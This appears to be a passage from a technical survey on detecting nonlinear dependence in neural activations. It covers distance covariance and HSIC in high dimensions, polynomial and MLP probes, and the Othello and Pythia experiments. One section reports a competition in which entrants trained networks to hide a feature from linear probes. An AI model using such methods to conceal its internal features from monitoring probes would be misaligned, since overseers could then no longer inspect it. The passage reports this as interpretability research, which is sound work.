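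Distance covariance detects the two-bit equality concept. Two random activations differ in neither coordinate, one coordinate or both with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so their distance is 0, 2 or $2\sqrt2$. With labels coded as 0 and 1, the distance between two labels is 1 when exactly one coordinate differs and 0 otherwise. The first term of the squared distance covariance, the mean product of the two distances, is therefore ½ × 2 = 1. The average distance is about 1.707 between activations and 0.5 between labels, and by symmetry the other terms sum to −1.707 × 0.5. The squared distance covariance is therefore about 0.146, although no linear probe achieves a lower cross-entropy than guessing.

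If we use squared distances between activations (0, 4 and 8), the same calculation gives 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 0. In this example, the sensitivity to nonlinear dependence comes entirely from the square root in the Euclidean distance.

### Why many dimensions hide nonlinear dependence

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Distance-based and RKHS-based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension*, proved that the square root stops helping when the number of dimensions grows much faster than the number of examples. If $X$ has $d$ coordinates and $Y$ has $q$, the sample statistic is then approximately

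$$\mathrm{dCov}_n^2(X,Y) \approx \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sum_{j=1}^{q} \mathrm{cov}_n^2(x_i,y_j),$$

where $\tau$ is a scale factor and $\mathrm{cov}_n^2$ estimates the squared covariance of two coordinates. Everything on the right-hand side is a covariance, so the test can detect only linear dependence.

The proof starts from the fact that a squared distance is a sum of $d$ contributions, one from each coordinate. If the coordinates are only weakly related, this sum grows in proportion to $d$ while its random variation grows only like $\sqrt d$. Almost all pairs of points are then nearly the same distance apart. Let $\tau_X^2$ be the average squared distance and $L$ the relative deviation of a particular pair from it. Then

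$$\frac{|X-X'|}{\tau_X} = \sqrt{1+L} \approx 1 + \frac{L}{2}.$$

The square root is almost a straight line over such a narrow range, so distances behave like squared distances. A squared distance equals $|x|^2 + |x'|^2 - 2x\cdot x'$. The terms $|x|^2$ and $|x'|^2$ each involve only one example, and the subtractions in the definition of distance covariance cancel them. For variables with mean zero, the average of $(x\cdot x')(y\cdot y')$ is the sum of squared covariances.

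HSIC has the same problem because a smooth kernel is also nearly linear over a narrow range. Zhu and colleagues proved the corresponding result for HSIC, including when the bandwidth is the median distance.

To see how large the effect is, suppose we add 4,094 independent standard Gaussian coordinates to the two-bit activation. The noise then adds about 8,188 to the squared distance between two activations, while the two bits add 0, 4 or 8. The next table compares a linear concept (whether $a=+1$) with the equality concept. When the labels are unrelated to the activations, the statistic has a random error of about $0.5/n$ with $n$ examples. The last column shows how many examples would make the true value three times that error.

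| Concept | dCov², 2 coordinates | dCov², 4,096 coordinates | Examples needed with 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a=+1$ | 0.354 | 0.0055 | about 270 |
| $a=b$ | 0.146 | 0.0000007 | about 2.2 million |

Both concepts get harder to detect, but the equality concept gets harder much faster. Its distance covariance is still above zero, as the definition guarantees, but this is of little use with a few thousand examples.

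Zhu and colleagues' simulations show that the loss begins well before thousands of dimensions. They gave $X$ and $Y$ the same number of coordinates and made each coordinate of $Y$ a function of the matching coordinate of $X$, chosen so that all covariances were zero. The table gives the share of 5,000 simulated datasets, each with 60 examples, in which a test at the 5% level detected the dependence.

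| Relation | Coordinates in each | dCov | HSIC, Gaussian kernel | HSIC, Laplacian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y=x^2$ | 5 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| $y=x^2$ | 30 | 35% | 36% | 78% |
| $y=\log\lvert x\rvert$ | 5 | 80% | 81% | 100% |
| $y=\log\lvert x\rvert$ | 30 | 12% | 12% | 22% |
| $y=x^2$, correlated $x$ | 30 | 82% | 92% | 100% |

The Laplacian kernel, $e^{-|x-x'|/\gamma}$, kept more of its power than the Gaussian one. Power was also much higher when neighbouring coordinates of $X$ were correlated.

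### Testing one coordinate at a time

Zhu and colleagues suggest calculating the distance covariance for each pair of coordinates and summing the results. Each calculation involves only two numbers, so distances vary enough for the square root to matter. *Testing mutual independence in high dimension via distance covariance* (Yao, Zhang and Shao, 2016) had already used such sums to test whether the coordinates of a single vector are independent of each other. In every setting in the table above, the coordinate-wise test detected the dependence in essentially all datasets. It loses a little power when the dependence is linear. For Gaussian data with independent coordinates within each vector, the quantity that determines the test's power falls by at most about 21%.

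A coordinate-wise test cannot detect the equality concept, because neither $a$ nor $b$ alone carries any information about it. This failure depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees gives the coordinates $u=(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $v=(a-b)/\sqrt2$. For "equal" inputs $u$ is $\pm\sqrt2$, and for "unequal" inputs it is 0, so $u$ alone determines the concept and a coordinate-wise test would detect the concept. A linear probe fails in either set of axes. We rarely know in advance which axes suit a concept, so a negative coordinate-wise result is hard to interpret.

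Chakraborty and Zhang propose a compromise that divides the coordinates into small groups and takes the square root of the sum of the distances within groups. In high dimensions, the measure behaves like a sum of distance covariances between groups, so it can detect the equality concept if $a$ and $b$ are in the same group. If a researcher divided 4,096 coordinates into pairs at random, $a$ and $b$ would have a 1 in 4,095 chance of being paired. They say that choosing groups may require knowledge of the subject, and leave an algorithm for finding the best grouping to future work.

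### When the label is yes or no

The theorem of Zhu and colleagues assumes that both variables have many dimensions, whereas a concept label has only one. For yes/no labels, we can use results about two-sample tests, which ask whether two sets of points come from the same distribution. The energy distance between activations with the concept ($X_1$) and without it ($X_0$) is

$$\mathrm{ED} = 2E|X_1-X_0| - E|X_1-X_1'| - E|X_0-X_0'|.$$

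If a share $p$ of the inputs has the concept, then $\mathrm{dCov}^2 = 2p^2(1-p)^2\,\mathrm{ED}$, so distance covariance and energy distance are equivalent for a fixed $p$. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the kernel version of energy distance.

Chakraborty and Zhang showed that in high dimensions the leading part of the energy distance is zero exactly when the two classes have the same mean and the same total variance. Zhu and Shao (2019) showed in *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension* that, as a result, permutation tests based on energy distance or MMD are reliable when the classes differ enough in their means or total variance. If both differences are small and the classes' covariance matrices are also similar (the sum of squared differences between their entries is small relative to $d$), the tests lose much of their power, and with a fixed number of examples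 they may reject no more often than their false-alarm rate.

With a yes/no label, then, these tests can detect a difference in total variance between the classes, which is one kind of nonlinear dependence. If a concept made activations more spread out without moving their average, a linear probe would do no better than a constant guess. The difference has to be fairly large for the tests to detect it. Zhu and Shao ran simulations with 500 coordinates and samples of 70 and 30, in which some coordinates had a standard deviation 5% larger in one class. The energy-distance and MMD tests had very little power to detect this, but two competing tests did detect it.

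The equality concept meets all the conditions for failure. Both classes have the same mean and variance in every coordinate. Their covariance matrices differ only in the covariance between $a$ and $b$, which is +1 in one class and −1 in the other. This entry appears twice in the matrix, so the sum of squared differences is 8, which is negligible compared with 4,096.

Zhu and Shao also studied a version that adds up absolute differences between coordinates instead of taking the Euclidean distance. The energy distance then becomes the sum of the energy distances for each coordinate, so the test responds to any difference in the distribution of individual coordinates. In simulations where some coordinates were Gaussian in one class and ±1 coin flips in the other, with the same mean and variance, only this version detected the difference. It still misses the equality concept, because $a$ and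 $b$ each have the same distribution in both classes.

### How many examples would be enough

Zhu and colleagues conjecture that no test can detect every kind of dependence between high-dimensional variables with a fixed number of examples. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Asymptotic Distributions of High-Dimensional Distance Correlation Inference*, proved that a test based on distance correlation (distance covariance rescaled to lie between 0 and 1) can detect some nonlinear dependence when the number of examples $n$ grows quickly enough relative to the dimension $d$. In cases like $y_j = x_j^2$, where $X$ is symmetric about zero and only nearby coordinates are related, all the covariances between $X$ and $Y$ are zero, but the test detects the dependence with near certainty if $d$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$.

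The two theorems cover very different amounts of data, so they don't conflict. When the coordinates are independent and identically distributed, the negative result requires $d$ to be much larger than $n^2$. With 4,096 coordinates, the negative result therefore needs far fewer than 64 examples, while the positive result needs far more than 16.8 million. These numbers come from growth rates and aren't exact thresholds, but most probing datasets clearly fall between them, where neither theorem applies.

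Gao and colleagues' positive result probably overstates how many examples the test needs. Han and Shen (2021), in *Generalized Kernel Distance Covariance in High Dimensions*, derived the test's exact power for Gaussian data when both variables have many dimensions. For a wide range of kernels and bandwidths, the power depends only on $n\cdot\mathrm{dCor}^2/\sqrt2$, where $\mathrm{dCor}$ is the distance correlation. Detection becomes certain exactly when $n\cdot\mathrm{dCor}^2$ grows without limit, and they proved that no test can improve on this rate in the worst case. Gao and colleagues' general theorem requires $\sqrt n\cdot\mathrm{dCor}^2$ to grow without limit, which is a much stronger condition.

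All dependence between jointly Gaussian variables is linear, so the exact formula does not cover the nonlinear cases that matter most here. For relations like $y_j=x_j^2$, Gao and colleagues proved that the squared distance correlation is at least of order $1/d$. If the formula's condition also held for these relations, $n$ would need to be large compared with $d$ rather than $d^2$. The simulations are roughly consistent with this. Zhu and colleagues found a power of 35% with two examples per coordinate ($n=60$, $d=30$). Gao and colleagues found 82% with five ($n=100$, $d=20$) and 96% with about six ($n=160$, $d=26$).

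If this pattern continued, tens of thousands of examples might be enough for 4,096 coordinates. But in those simulations, every coordinate of $X$ contributed to the relation. A concept that depends on only two of 4,096 coordinates produces a far weaker signal, which is why the earlier case needed about 2.2 million examples. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (2022) reports similar limits for MMD. Under its assumptions, the test can detect only differences in the first two moments (means, variances and covariances) if the number of examples grows more slowly than $d^{3/2}$, and only differences in the first four moments if it grows more slowly than $d^{7/2}$.

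Gao and colleagues also found a case where ordinary distance correlation, which tests all the coordinates together, had much higher power than the coordinate-wise version. In this case, $Y$ was a single number, the squared sum of all the coordinates of $X$ divided by $d$, so each coordinate alone carried very little information about it. This is closer to a probing problem, because $Y$ has one dimension and depends on many coordinates jointly.

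They then applied their test to the daily returns of 496 stocks and 22 cryptocurrencies, using windows of 66 trading days. After correcting for the number of windows, they found significant dependence in two periods, but none with the RV coefficient, a linear measure. They take this as evidence that a nonlinear measure is more powerful, but it does not show that the dependence was nonlinear. With so few days and so many stocks, distance correlation may respond mainly to linear dependence. Comparing the distance correlation of the returns with that of Fourier surrogates would better test whether the dependence was nonlinear.

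### When coordinates are strongly related

The negative theorems assume that relations among the coordinates of $X$ are weak enough for distances to concentrate around one value. Activations may violate this assumption. For Gaussian data, a formula from Zhu and colleagues simplifies to

$$E[L^2] = \frac{2}{d_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

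where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal axes of the data. The effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$ equals $d$ if all these variances are the same and is close to 1 if a single direction dominates. With 4,096 equal variances, distances typically differ from their average by about 1%. With an effective dimension of 20, they differ by about 16%, and the square root is noticeably curved over that range.

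Many transformer activations have a few very large coordinates, which lower the activations' effective dimension. Distance covariance should therefore be more sensitive to nonlinear dependence than the number of coordinates suggests, as it was in the simulation with correlated coordinates.

Low effective dimension does not guarantee that a test will detect the concept, because the dominant directions may be unrelated to it. Suppose we move all the noise variance in the 4,096-coordinate example into one Gaussian coordinate with variance 4,094. Some pairs of activations now have nearly the same noise value, so the distance between the two activations in such a pair depends mostly on $a$ and $b$. By the same calculation as before, the number of examples needed to detect the equality concept falls from 2.2 million to about 56,000, which is still more than many probing studies have.

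### Estimating mutual information

Another option is to estimate the mutual information between activation and label directly. Sorting values into bins, as in the stock studies, is impossible with thousands of coordinates because almost every bin would be empty. Nearest-neighbour estimators use small neighbourhoods instead. For a yes/no label, one version finds the distance from each activation to its $k$-th nearest neighbour of the same class, then counts how many activations of either class lie within that distance. If most of them share the activation's class, the activation is informative about the label. Apart from small-sample corrections, the estimate is the average logarithm of the ratio of the class's local share to its overall share.

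This method also relies on distances, so it has the same weakness. In the 4,096-coordinate example, reversing both $a$ and $b$ adds 8 to a squared distance of about 8,188, while the noise alone makes squared distances vary by about 181. An activation's nearest neighbours are therefore almost unrelated to its values of $a$ and $b$, and the estimate will be close to zero even though the true mutual information is 1 bit.

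Neural estimators avoid distances by training a network to find the dependence. For a yes/no label, the simplest kind is an ordinary nonlinear probe, since any probe satisfies

$$I(h;z) \ge H(z) - \text{expected cross-entropy}.$$

If the two classes are balanced and the probe has a cross-entropy of 0.7 bits on fresh data, the activation contains at least 0.3 bits of information about the label. This estimate depends on the probe and how much it was trained, and the true value may be much higher.

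Other neural estimators train a network to distinguish real pairs of activation and label from shuffled ones. They can be unstable when mutual information is high, and no method can guarantee a lower bound on it much above $\log n$ from $n$ examples without further assumptions. That limit matters little for probing, because the mutual information between activations and a yes/no label is at most 1 bit.

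### A nonlinear probe as an independence test

The classifier two-sample test turns any probe into a test of independence. A researcher trains the probe on one part of the data and measures its accuracy on the rest, then shuffles the held-out labels many times and recalculates the accuracy each time. If the activation and label are independent, the real arrangement of the labels is as likely as any shuffled one, so the rank-based p-value used for surrogates is valid for any probe and any number of dimensions. This holds only if the examples are independent of each other and the researcher doesn't use the held-out labels to choose the probe.

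For example, with 1,000 held-out examples in two equal classes, a probe's accuracy would average 50% if the labels were unrelated to the activations, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. An accuracy of 55% would have a p-value of about 0.001, which would be strong evidence of some dependence even though the probe is a poor classifier.

The choice of probe affects only the test's power, but the effect can be enormous. Distance covariance weights each direction only by its size, whereas a probe can learn to ignore directions that don't help. In the 4,096-coordinate example, a researcher could multiply every pair of different coordinates and check whether each product's average differs between the classes. The product $ab$ matches the label perfectly. With about 100 examples, none of the other products is likely to come close by chance, even though there are about 8.4 million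 of them.

So 100 examples can be enough where distance covariance needs 2.2 million. The search needs fewer examples because it guesses the right form of dependence, a product of two coordinates. If $a$ and $b$ were each spread over many coordinates, each product would contain only a small part of the signal, and the search would need more data. A general-purpose neural network might also fail to find the product from so few examples, leaving its accuracy near 50%.

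The classifier test's null hypothesis is still independence, so testing for nonlinear dependence requires comparing probe gaps on data and surrogates, as described earlier. Another approach is to subtract the class means and test whether the residuals are independent of the label, which is the hypothesis behind shuffled-residual surrogates. This test must re-estimate the class means after every shuffle to keep the real and shuffled data comparable. In thousands of dimensions, distance covariance would mostly detect whether one class is more spread out than the other, whereas a trained probe could also find relations like $a=b$.

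## Experiments where the encoding is known to be nonlinear

A trained probe whose form suits a nonlinear relation can find it with far fewer examples than distance covariance needs. We can more easily see what different probes miss when we know how an activation encodes a concept. Researchers have built such cases from artificial activations and from combinations of features in language models, and one organisation trained a network to hide a feature. The Othello network mentioned earlier is also useful because its encoding looked nonlinear until researchers changed the labels.

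### Why polynomials are a natural next step

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, begin by observing that the coordinates of an activation are partly arbitrary. The last step of a language model multiplies the final activation $h$ by a weight matrix $\Lambda$ to get a score for each possible next token. For any invertible matrix $M$, a network with the activation $Mh$ and the output matrix $\Lambda M^{-1}$ gives the same scores.

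Lee and Kondor proved the converse. If two networks have final activations of the same size and always give the same scores, their activations must be related by an invertible matrix, provided the activations span the whole space and the output matrices have full rank. If the output step also adds a constant to each score, the activations can differ by a shift as well, so the general relation is an affine map, $h' = Mh + b$.

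They conclude that a family of probes should not depend on the choice of coordinates. If it contains the probe $f(h)$, it should also contain $f(Mh+b)$ for every invertible matrix $M$ and shift $b$. They also want the family to be simple, meaning that every probe in it is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite list of functions. Apart from the family that contains only zero, the only families of continuous functions that meet both conditions are the polynomials up to some maximum degree. Linear probes have a maximum degree of 1, and quadratic probes have a maximum degree of 2.

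The proof uses three kinds of coordinate change:

1. **Shifts.** A family that contains $f(x)$ also contains the difference $f(x+\varepsilon)-f(x)$, and in the limit it contains the derivatives of $f$. In a finite-dimensional family this leaves only polynomials, exponentials (including sines and cosines), and their products and sums.
2. **Rescaling.** A family that contains $e^{x}$ also contains $e^{2x}$, $e^{3x}$ and so on. None of these is a weighted sum of the others, so no finite list can produce them all. This removes the exponentials.
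3. **Mixing coordinates.** A family that contains $x_1^2$ also contains $(x_1+x_2)^2$, and therefore the product $x_1x_2$. In the same way, one polynomial of the highest degree generates all the others of that degree, and their derivatives supply the lower degrees.

A probe that uses only a few selected products of coordinates stops working after such changes. Lee and Kondor fitted a probe with 50 products to artificial data in 64 dimensions. Expressing the same probe exactly in new coordinates would take many more products, and when they kept only the original 50, its predictions were far worse than a constant guess. The earlier search over products of coordinate pairs has the same weakness, because it works best when $a$ and $b$ are each encoded in a separate coordinate.

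A full quadratic probe avoids this problem but has about 8.4 million parameters for an activation with 4,096 coordinates. Lee and Kondor prefer a rank-1 quadratic probe, which multiplies just two weighted sums:

$$f(h) = \alpha\,(u\cdot h + b_1)(v\cdot h + b_2) + w\cdot h + c.$$

With 4,096 coordinates it has about 12,300 parameters, and it keeps the same form under any affine map.

The theorem is a weaker argument against neural-network probes than it may appear. A network with one hidden layer of 20 units, for example, also keeps its form under an affine map, because its first layer can absorb the change. It fails only the requirement about weighted sums, since adding two such networks can require 40 units. The rank-1 probe also fails that requirement, because the sum of two products is not usually a single product.

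The practical evidence is more favourable to polynomials. Lee and Kondor retrained several probes on features from a small language model after each of 20 random affine changes. The rank-1 probe had an average AUROC of 0.985, with a standard deviation of 0.001. A neural network with a similar number of parameters averaged 0.848 and varied by 0.19. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that their symmetry argument applies to the final layer, and that earlier layers may not have the same freedom of coordinates.

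### Artificial encodings of known degree

Lee and Kondor used a random affine map to embed the two-bit equality concept in 64 dimensions. A linear probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 50.1%, and a full quadratic probe had 100%. The linear result follows from the equal-means theorem, because the two classes have equal means and an affine map keeps them equal, so more data would not have improved it.

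The test was easy for the quadratic probe because an affine map sends the four combinations of signs to only four points. The activations therefore had none of the unrelated variation that made the same concept hard to detect in the 4,096-coordinate example.

Their next experiment used concepts of higher degree. They placed $2N$ points evenly around a circle and gave neighbouring points opposite labels. With $N=2$, this is the two-bit example rotated by 45 degrees. For every $N$ from 2 to 8, a polynomial probe of degree $N-1$ performed at chance, while one of degree $N$ was 98.5–99.5% accurate on new points.

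We can see why by writing the angle of point $m$ as $\theta_m = \pi m/N$ and its label as $(-1)^m$. On a circle, any polynomial of degree $N-1$ or less is a sum of waves $\cos(j\theta)$ and $\sin(j\theta)$ with $j \le N-1$. For each of these waves,

$$\sum_{m=0}^{2N-1} (-1)^m \cos(j\theta_m) = 0,$$

and the same is true of the sines. The polynomial's average over the positive points therefore equals its average over the negative ones, so it cannot be above a threshold at all the positive points and below it at all the negative ones. The wave $\cos(N\theta)$ is a polynomial of degree $N$ and matches every label. For $N=3$, it equals $4x^3-3x$.

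A quadratic probe fails on six points with alternating labels for the same reason that a linear probe fails on four. If neither probe does better than a constant guess, a relation of degree three or higher could still be present.

### Combining features in language models

Lee and Kondor also used Pythia, a family of small open language models made for research. They gave the models sentences such as "A is true. B is false. C is true." and trained a linear probe for each of the three truth values. All three probes were perfect at every layer tested. They then used polynomials of increasing degree in the three probe scores to predict combinations of the truth values.

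A linear combination of the scores was enough to predict "A and B" and "most of the three are true". Predicting whether exactly one of A and B was true required a quadratic combination, and predicting whether an odd number of the three were true required a cubic one. On the odd-number task, linear combinations had an AUROC of 0.42–0.48, quadratic ones reached at most 0.68, and cubic ones reached at least 0.999. The required degree was the same at all six layers tested in each of two models.

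We can learn little about the models from this agreement across layers, because the polynomials could use only the three scores. If a layer had also stored the exclusive-or of A and B along a separate direction, the scores would not have included it. The experiment confirms the polynomial degree of each logical function when its inputs are linearly readable.

Their main result on natural text is about subject–verb agreement. They trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties such as part of speech, number and tense, and applied them to a subject and a verb. They then used the 60 scores for each pair to predict whether the two words had the same grammatical number. The table shows the AUROC on new pairs.

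| Pythia model | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-1 quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| 160 million parameters | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| 410 million parameters | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The full quadratic probe can represent everything the rank-1 probe can, yet it did worse. It has 1,830 quadratic features, and Lee and Kondor trained it on 4,000 pairs. Its AUROC on those pairs was at least 0.995, so it had largely memorised them. The gap between its training and test performance was 5 to 11 times as large as the rank-1 probe's. A researcher who tried only the full quadratic probe would have underestimated how much information the scores contained.

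An imbalance between singular and plural words could explain why the linear probe's AUROC is as high as about 0.74, even though the concept has the same form as the two-bit example. If 63% of the subjects and 63% of the verbs were singular, 74% of the matching pairs would consist of two singular words. Using the number of singular words in each pair as the score would then give an AUROC of 0.74.

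Agreement was quadratic by construction in this experiment, because the label was the product of the subject's and verb's values, with singular coded as +1 and plural as −1. Lee and Kondor also took the subject and verb from different sentences, to stop the probe from exploiting which sentence a word came from. The model therefore never processed the two words together and could not have computed whether they agreed. The results show that a linear combination of scores can miss a relation between two activations, but not that Pythia encodes agreement nonlinearly.

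The gain also depended on knowing which features to combine. When Lee and Kondor used the raw activations of the two words instead of the 30 grammatical probes, adding products of matching coordinates raised the AUROC only from 0.636 to 0.723 in the largest model. A researcher might run this probe as a quick check, but it is not the strongest possible nonlinear probe, because the products depend on the choice of axes.

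The gain was smaller for a concept with a practical use. A safety monitor might need to flag a chatbot that either complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. This concept is again a mismatch between two yes/no features. A quadratic combination of the scores for "harmful request" and "refusal" had an AUROC of about 0.975, compared with 0.906 for a linear combination.

For features that Lee and Kondor had not built as products, quadratic probes had almost no advantage over linear ones. For telling singular from plural nouns in the smallest model, the linear probe had a balanced accuracy of 91.9% and the full quadratic probe 91.7%. For combinations such as "a singular noun that is the subject", quadratic combinations of scores raised the AUROC by at most two percentage points, and cubic combinations added almost nothing more.

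### A feature hidden on purpose

The nonlinearity came from the label in the agreement experiment, but from the network in BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, a 2026 competition. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, trained a network to detect eight features of short texts, such as whether a text mentions a food or contains a question. One layer encoded seven of the features linearly and one nonlinearly. Entrants had to find the nonlinear feature and explain its geometry.

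There were only eight candidate features, so entrants trained a linear probe and a small neural-network probe for each and compared the two. In one solution, both probes had an AUROC of at least 0.995 for seven features. For the remaining feature, whether the text mentions a country, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.487 and the neural network's was 0.987.

The same entrant then fitted a quadratic probe, and most of its score depended on a single direction that was close to the linear direction for food. Texts that mention food were on one side of zero and the other texts were on the opposite side. Texts that mention a country were closer to zero than the rest, whichever side they were on. In a simplified version, the four combinations have these positions:

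| Position | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions food | no | no | yes | yes |
| Mentions a country | no | yes | yes | no |

The average position is zero both with and without a country, so a linear probe fails, but the squared position separates the two classes perfectly. In the real network, the squared position along the food direction predicted countries with an AUROC of 0.976. Another entrant reversed the relevant coordinate for texts without food, which raised a linear probe's accuracy from 43% to 93%.

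Linear probes could read the country feature with 99% accuracy at the layer just before the one where it was hidden, and with 96% accuracy at the layer just after. Each layer in this network receives only the previous layer's output, so the information must have been present in the layer between them. Linear probes at every layer would therefore have been enough to reveal that the probe at that layer had missed it. This inference is less secure in a transformer, because attention can bring in information from other tokens.

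Some entrants then tried to hide features in their own networks. One trained a network against a linear classifier for the country feature, which lowered the linear AUROC to 0.519, while a nonlinear probe still reached 0.974. Another team stored sentiment as the distance from the centre of a plane, but a linear probe on the whole layer was still 93% accurate because the other coordinates contained a linear copy. To hide a concept from linear probes, a network has to remove every linear trace of it, and ordinary training doesn't usually penalize those traces.

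### Othello and the choice of labels

Othello seemed for a time to be a natural example of a nonlinear encoding. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games, without giving it the rules or the board. The network learned to predict legal moves with a 0.01% error rate. To test whether it kept track of the board, they trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty.

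Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, while probes with one hidden layer were wrong on as few as 1.7%. On a network with random weights, both kinds had error rates of about 25–29%, so the nonlinear probe's accuracy on the trained network did not come simply from computing the board from the list of moves. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, the representation did not have a simple linear form.

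Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, examined the same network but labelled each stone "mine" or "yours" from the viewpoint of the player about to move, instead of by colour. This raised a linear probe's best accuracy from 75.0% to 99.6%, slightly above the 98.7% that a nonlinear probe reached on colours.

As noted earlier, a stone's colour depends on whether two bits are equal. Let $m$ be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

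$$c = m\,t.$$

If the network stores $m$ along one direction, that direction points towards black on odd-numbered moves and towards white on even-numbered ones. These opposite associations cancel for a linear probe trained on all moves, as in the two-bit example, but a probe trained only on odd-numbered moves should succeed.

The linear colour probes reached 80% accuracy in the first study and 75% in the second. About 53% of the squares in the data of Li and colleagues were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every stone at random would be right about 76% of the time. The linear probes may therefore have learned little more than which squares were occupied.

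*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) summarises the follow-up as finding that linear probes also work "if trained slightly differently". The important difference was that the follow-up's probes predicted ownership instead of colour. Both results are correct, because the network encodes ownership linearly and colour nonlinearly.

Other evidence also suggests that ownership is closer to what the network computes. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. When they changed a square's state by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, the network's predicted moves matched the altered board about as well as they did after Li and colleagues' more complicated edits with nonlinear probes.

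A gap between linear and nonlinear probes can therefore mean that the researcher has chosen labels that make the encoding nonlinear when other labels would make it linear. The gap is still informative. In the Othello experiments, nonlinear probes showed that the model's activations contained the board state before anyone had found the labels that made the encoding linear, and Nanda and colleagues could then look for a simpler description. For most concepts in a language model, nobody knows in advance which labels would make the encoding linear.

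### Storage by magnitude in recurrent networks

Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a nonlinear code that nobody had designed. They trained recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of tokens. Such networks read one token at a time and update a single hidden state. The trained networks stored the token at each position at a different order of magnitude rather than along a different direction. The smallest networks learned only this code, while larger ones had linear representations.

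Linear probes perform poorly on this code because a larger feature obscures a smaller one, as in the earlier ±3 example. If a network stores two signs in one number, $h = s_1 + 0.1\,s_2$, a linear probe can recover $s_1$ perfectly, but its best prediction of $s_2$ explains only about 1% of the variance in $s_2$. Identifying $s_1$ first, subtracting it from $h$, and reading $s_2$ from the remainder works better.

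The difference between small and large networks suggests that networks are more likely to use nonlinear codes when they are short of dimensions. This result is hard to extrapolate to language models, which have thousands of dimensions but also represent far more features than a network that only repeats sequences.

These cases show that a linear probe can miss a concept entirely even when the activation determines it almost perfectly, but they don't show how often this happens. Lee and Kondor chose targets that were products, BlueDot trained its network to have a nonlinear feature, and the Othello result depended on labelling stones by colour. Only the recurrent networks developed a nonlinear code for their own task without being designed to, and the larger ones had linear representations. Estimating the frequency requires testing ordinary concepts in trained language models, chosen without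 regard to whether linear probes fail on them.

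## Linear and nonlinear probes compared on trained language models

Researchers have compared linear and nonlinear probes on several ordinary concepts in trained language models, and the gap in performance is usually small. But differences in how researchers train and test the two probes can create a gap when the encoding is linear, or hide one when the encoding is nonlinear.

The nonlinear probe in most of these studies is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network that computes several weighted sums of the activation, sets the negative ones to zero and combines the results. A wide enough MLP can reproduce any linear probe, so with unlimited data and perfect training it would never do worse than one. In practice MLPs often do worse, so the measured gap between the two probes depends on the data and training as well as on how the language model encodes the concept.

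### Control tasks and selectivity

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, which check whether a probe has just memorised which label goes with which word. The researcher gives every word a fixed random label, so "walked" might have label 3 wherever it occurs, and trains an identical probe to predict these labels. Because the labels have no connection with grammar, the probe can predict them on new sentences only if it recognises the word and has memorised its label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

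Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, used control tasks to compare linear and MLP probes across 25 language models and six languages. The probes predicted a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme, the dictionary form that "walk" and "walked" share. The English data contained 54,816 words, with eight kinds of inflection and 7,848 lexemes.

Their results show why a control task is useful. At the input layer of Pythia-6.9B, a linear probe identified the inflection of 94.2% of words, but its selectivity was only 1.7 percentage points. The probe could learn almost any labelling of the words at that layer, so its high accuracy is weak evidence that the layer represents inflection. At the middle layer its accuracy was only slightly higher, at 97.4%, but its selectivity was 41.6 points, because individual words had become harder for the probe to recognise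 while inflection was still easy to read.

### Inflection and word identity

Li and Subramani compared linear and MLP probes on English words at the middle layer of 19 models. The linear probe identified the inflection of 94–98% of words, and in every model the MLP's accuracy was within 1.6 points of the linear probe's. For lexemes, the linear probe's accuracy was lower, at 59–87%, and the MLP was more accurate in 17 of the 19 models, by 3 to 29 points.

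Li and Subramani find that the MLP's selectivity is mostly close to or below the linear probe's in English, Chinese, German, French and Russian. They infer that some of the MLP's extra accuracy on lexemes comes from memorisation, so accuracy alone would overstate how much linear probes miss about which word an activation belongs to. In Turkish, however, the MLP is more selective in several models, especially for lexemes.

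The next table breaks this difference into its parts for four cases, picked to show how it can arise. Figures are percentages, except in the last column, which is in percentage points. Each control accuracy is the published accuracy minus the published selectivity.

| Model, depth and property | Linear, real | MLP, real | Linear, control | MLP, control | Selectivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
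| Llama-3.1-8B, middle, inflection | 97.4 | 97.7 | 49.2 | 56.3 | −6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, middle, inflection | 95.9 | 95.6 | 37.0 | 30.9 | +5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, middle, lexeme | 61.0 | 90.1 | 49.3 | 80.5 | −2.1 |
| Goldfish Turkish, 25%, lexeme | 97.3 | 53.6 | 96.5 | 35.1 | +17.7 |

In the first two rows, the two probes are almost equally accurate on inflection. The selectivity gap comes almost entirely from the control task, where the MLP learned random labels better than the linear probe in one model and worse in the other. We therefore can't infer from the sign of the gap whether the model encodes inflection nonlinearly.

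The Turkish result is even more misleading. The MLP was far less accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it trailed by even more on the control task, so its selectivity was higher. A reader who saw only the selectivity gap of +17.7 points might conclude that Turkish lexemes are encoded nonlinearly, even though the linear probe identified 97.3% of them.

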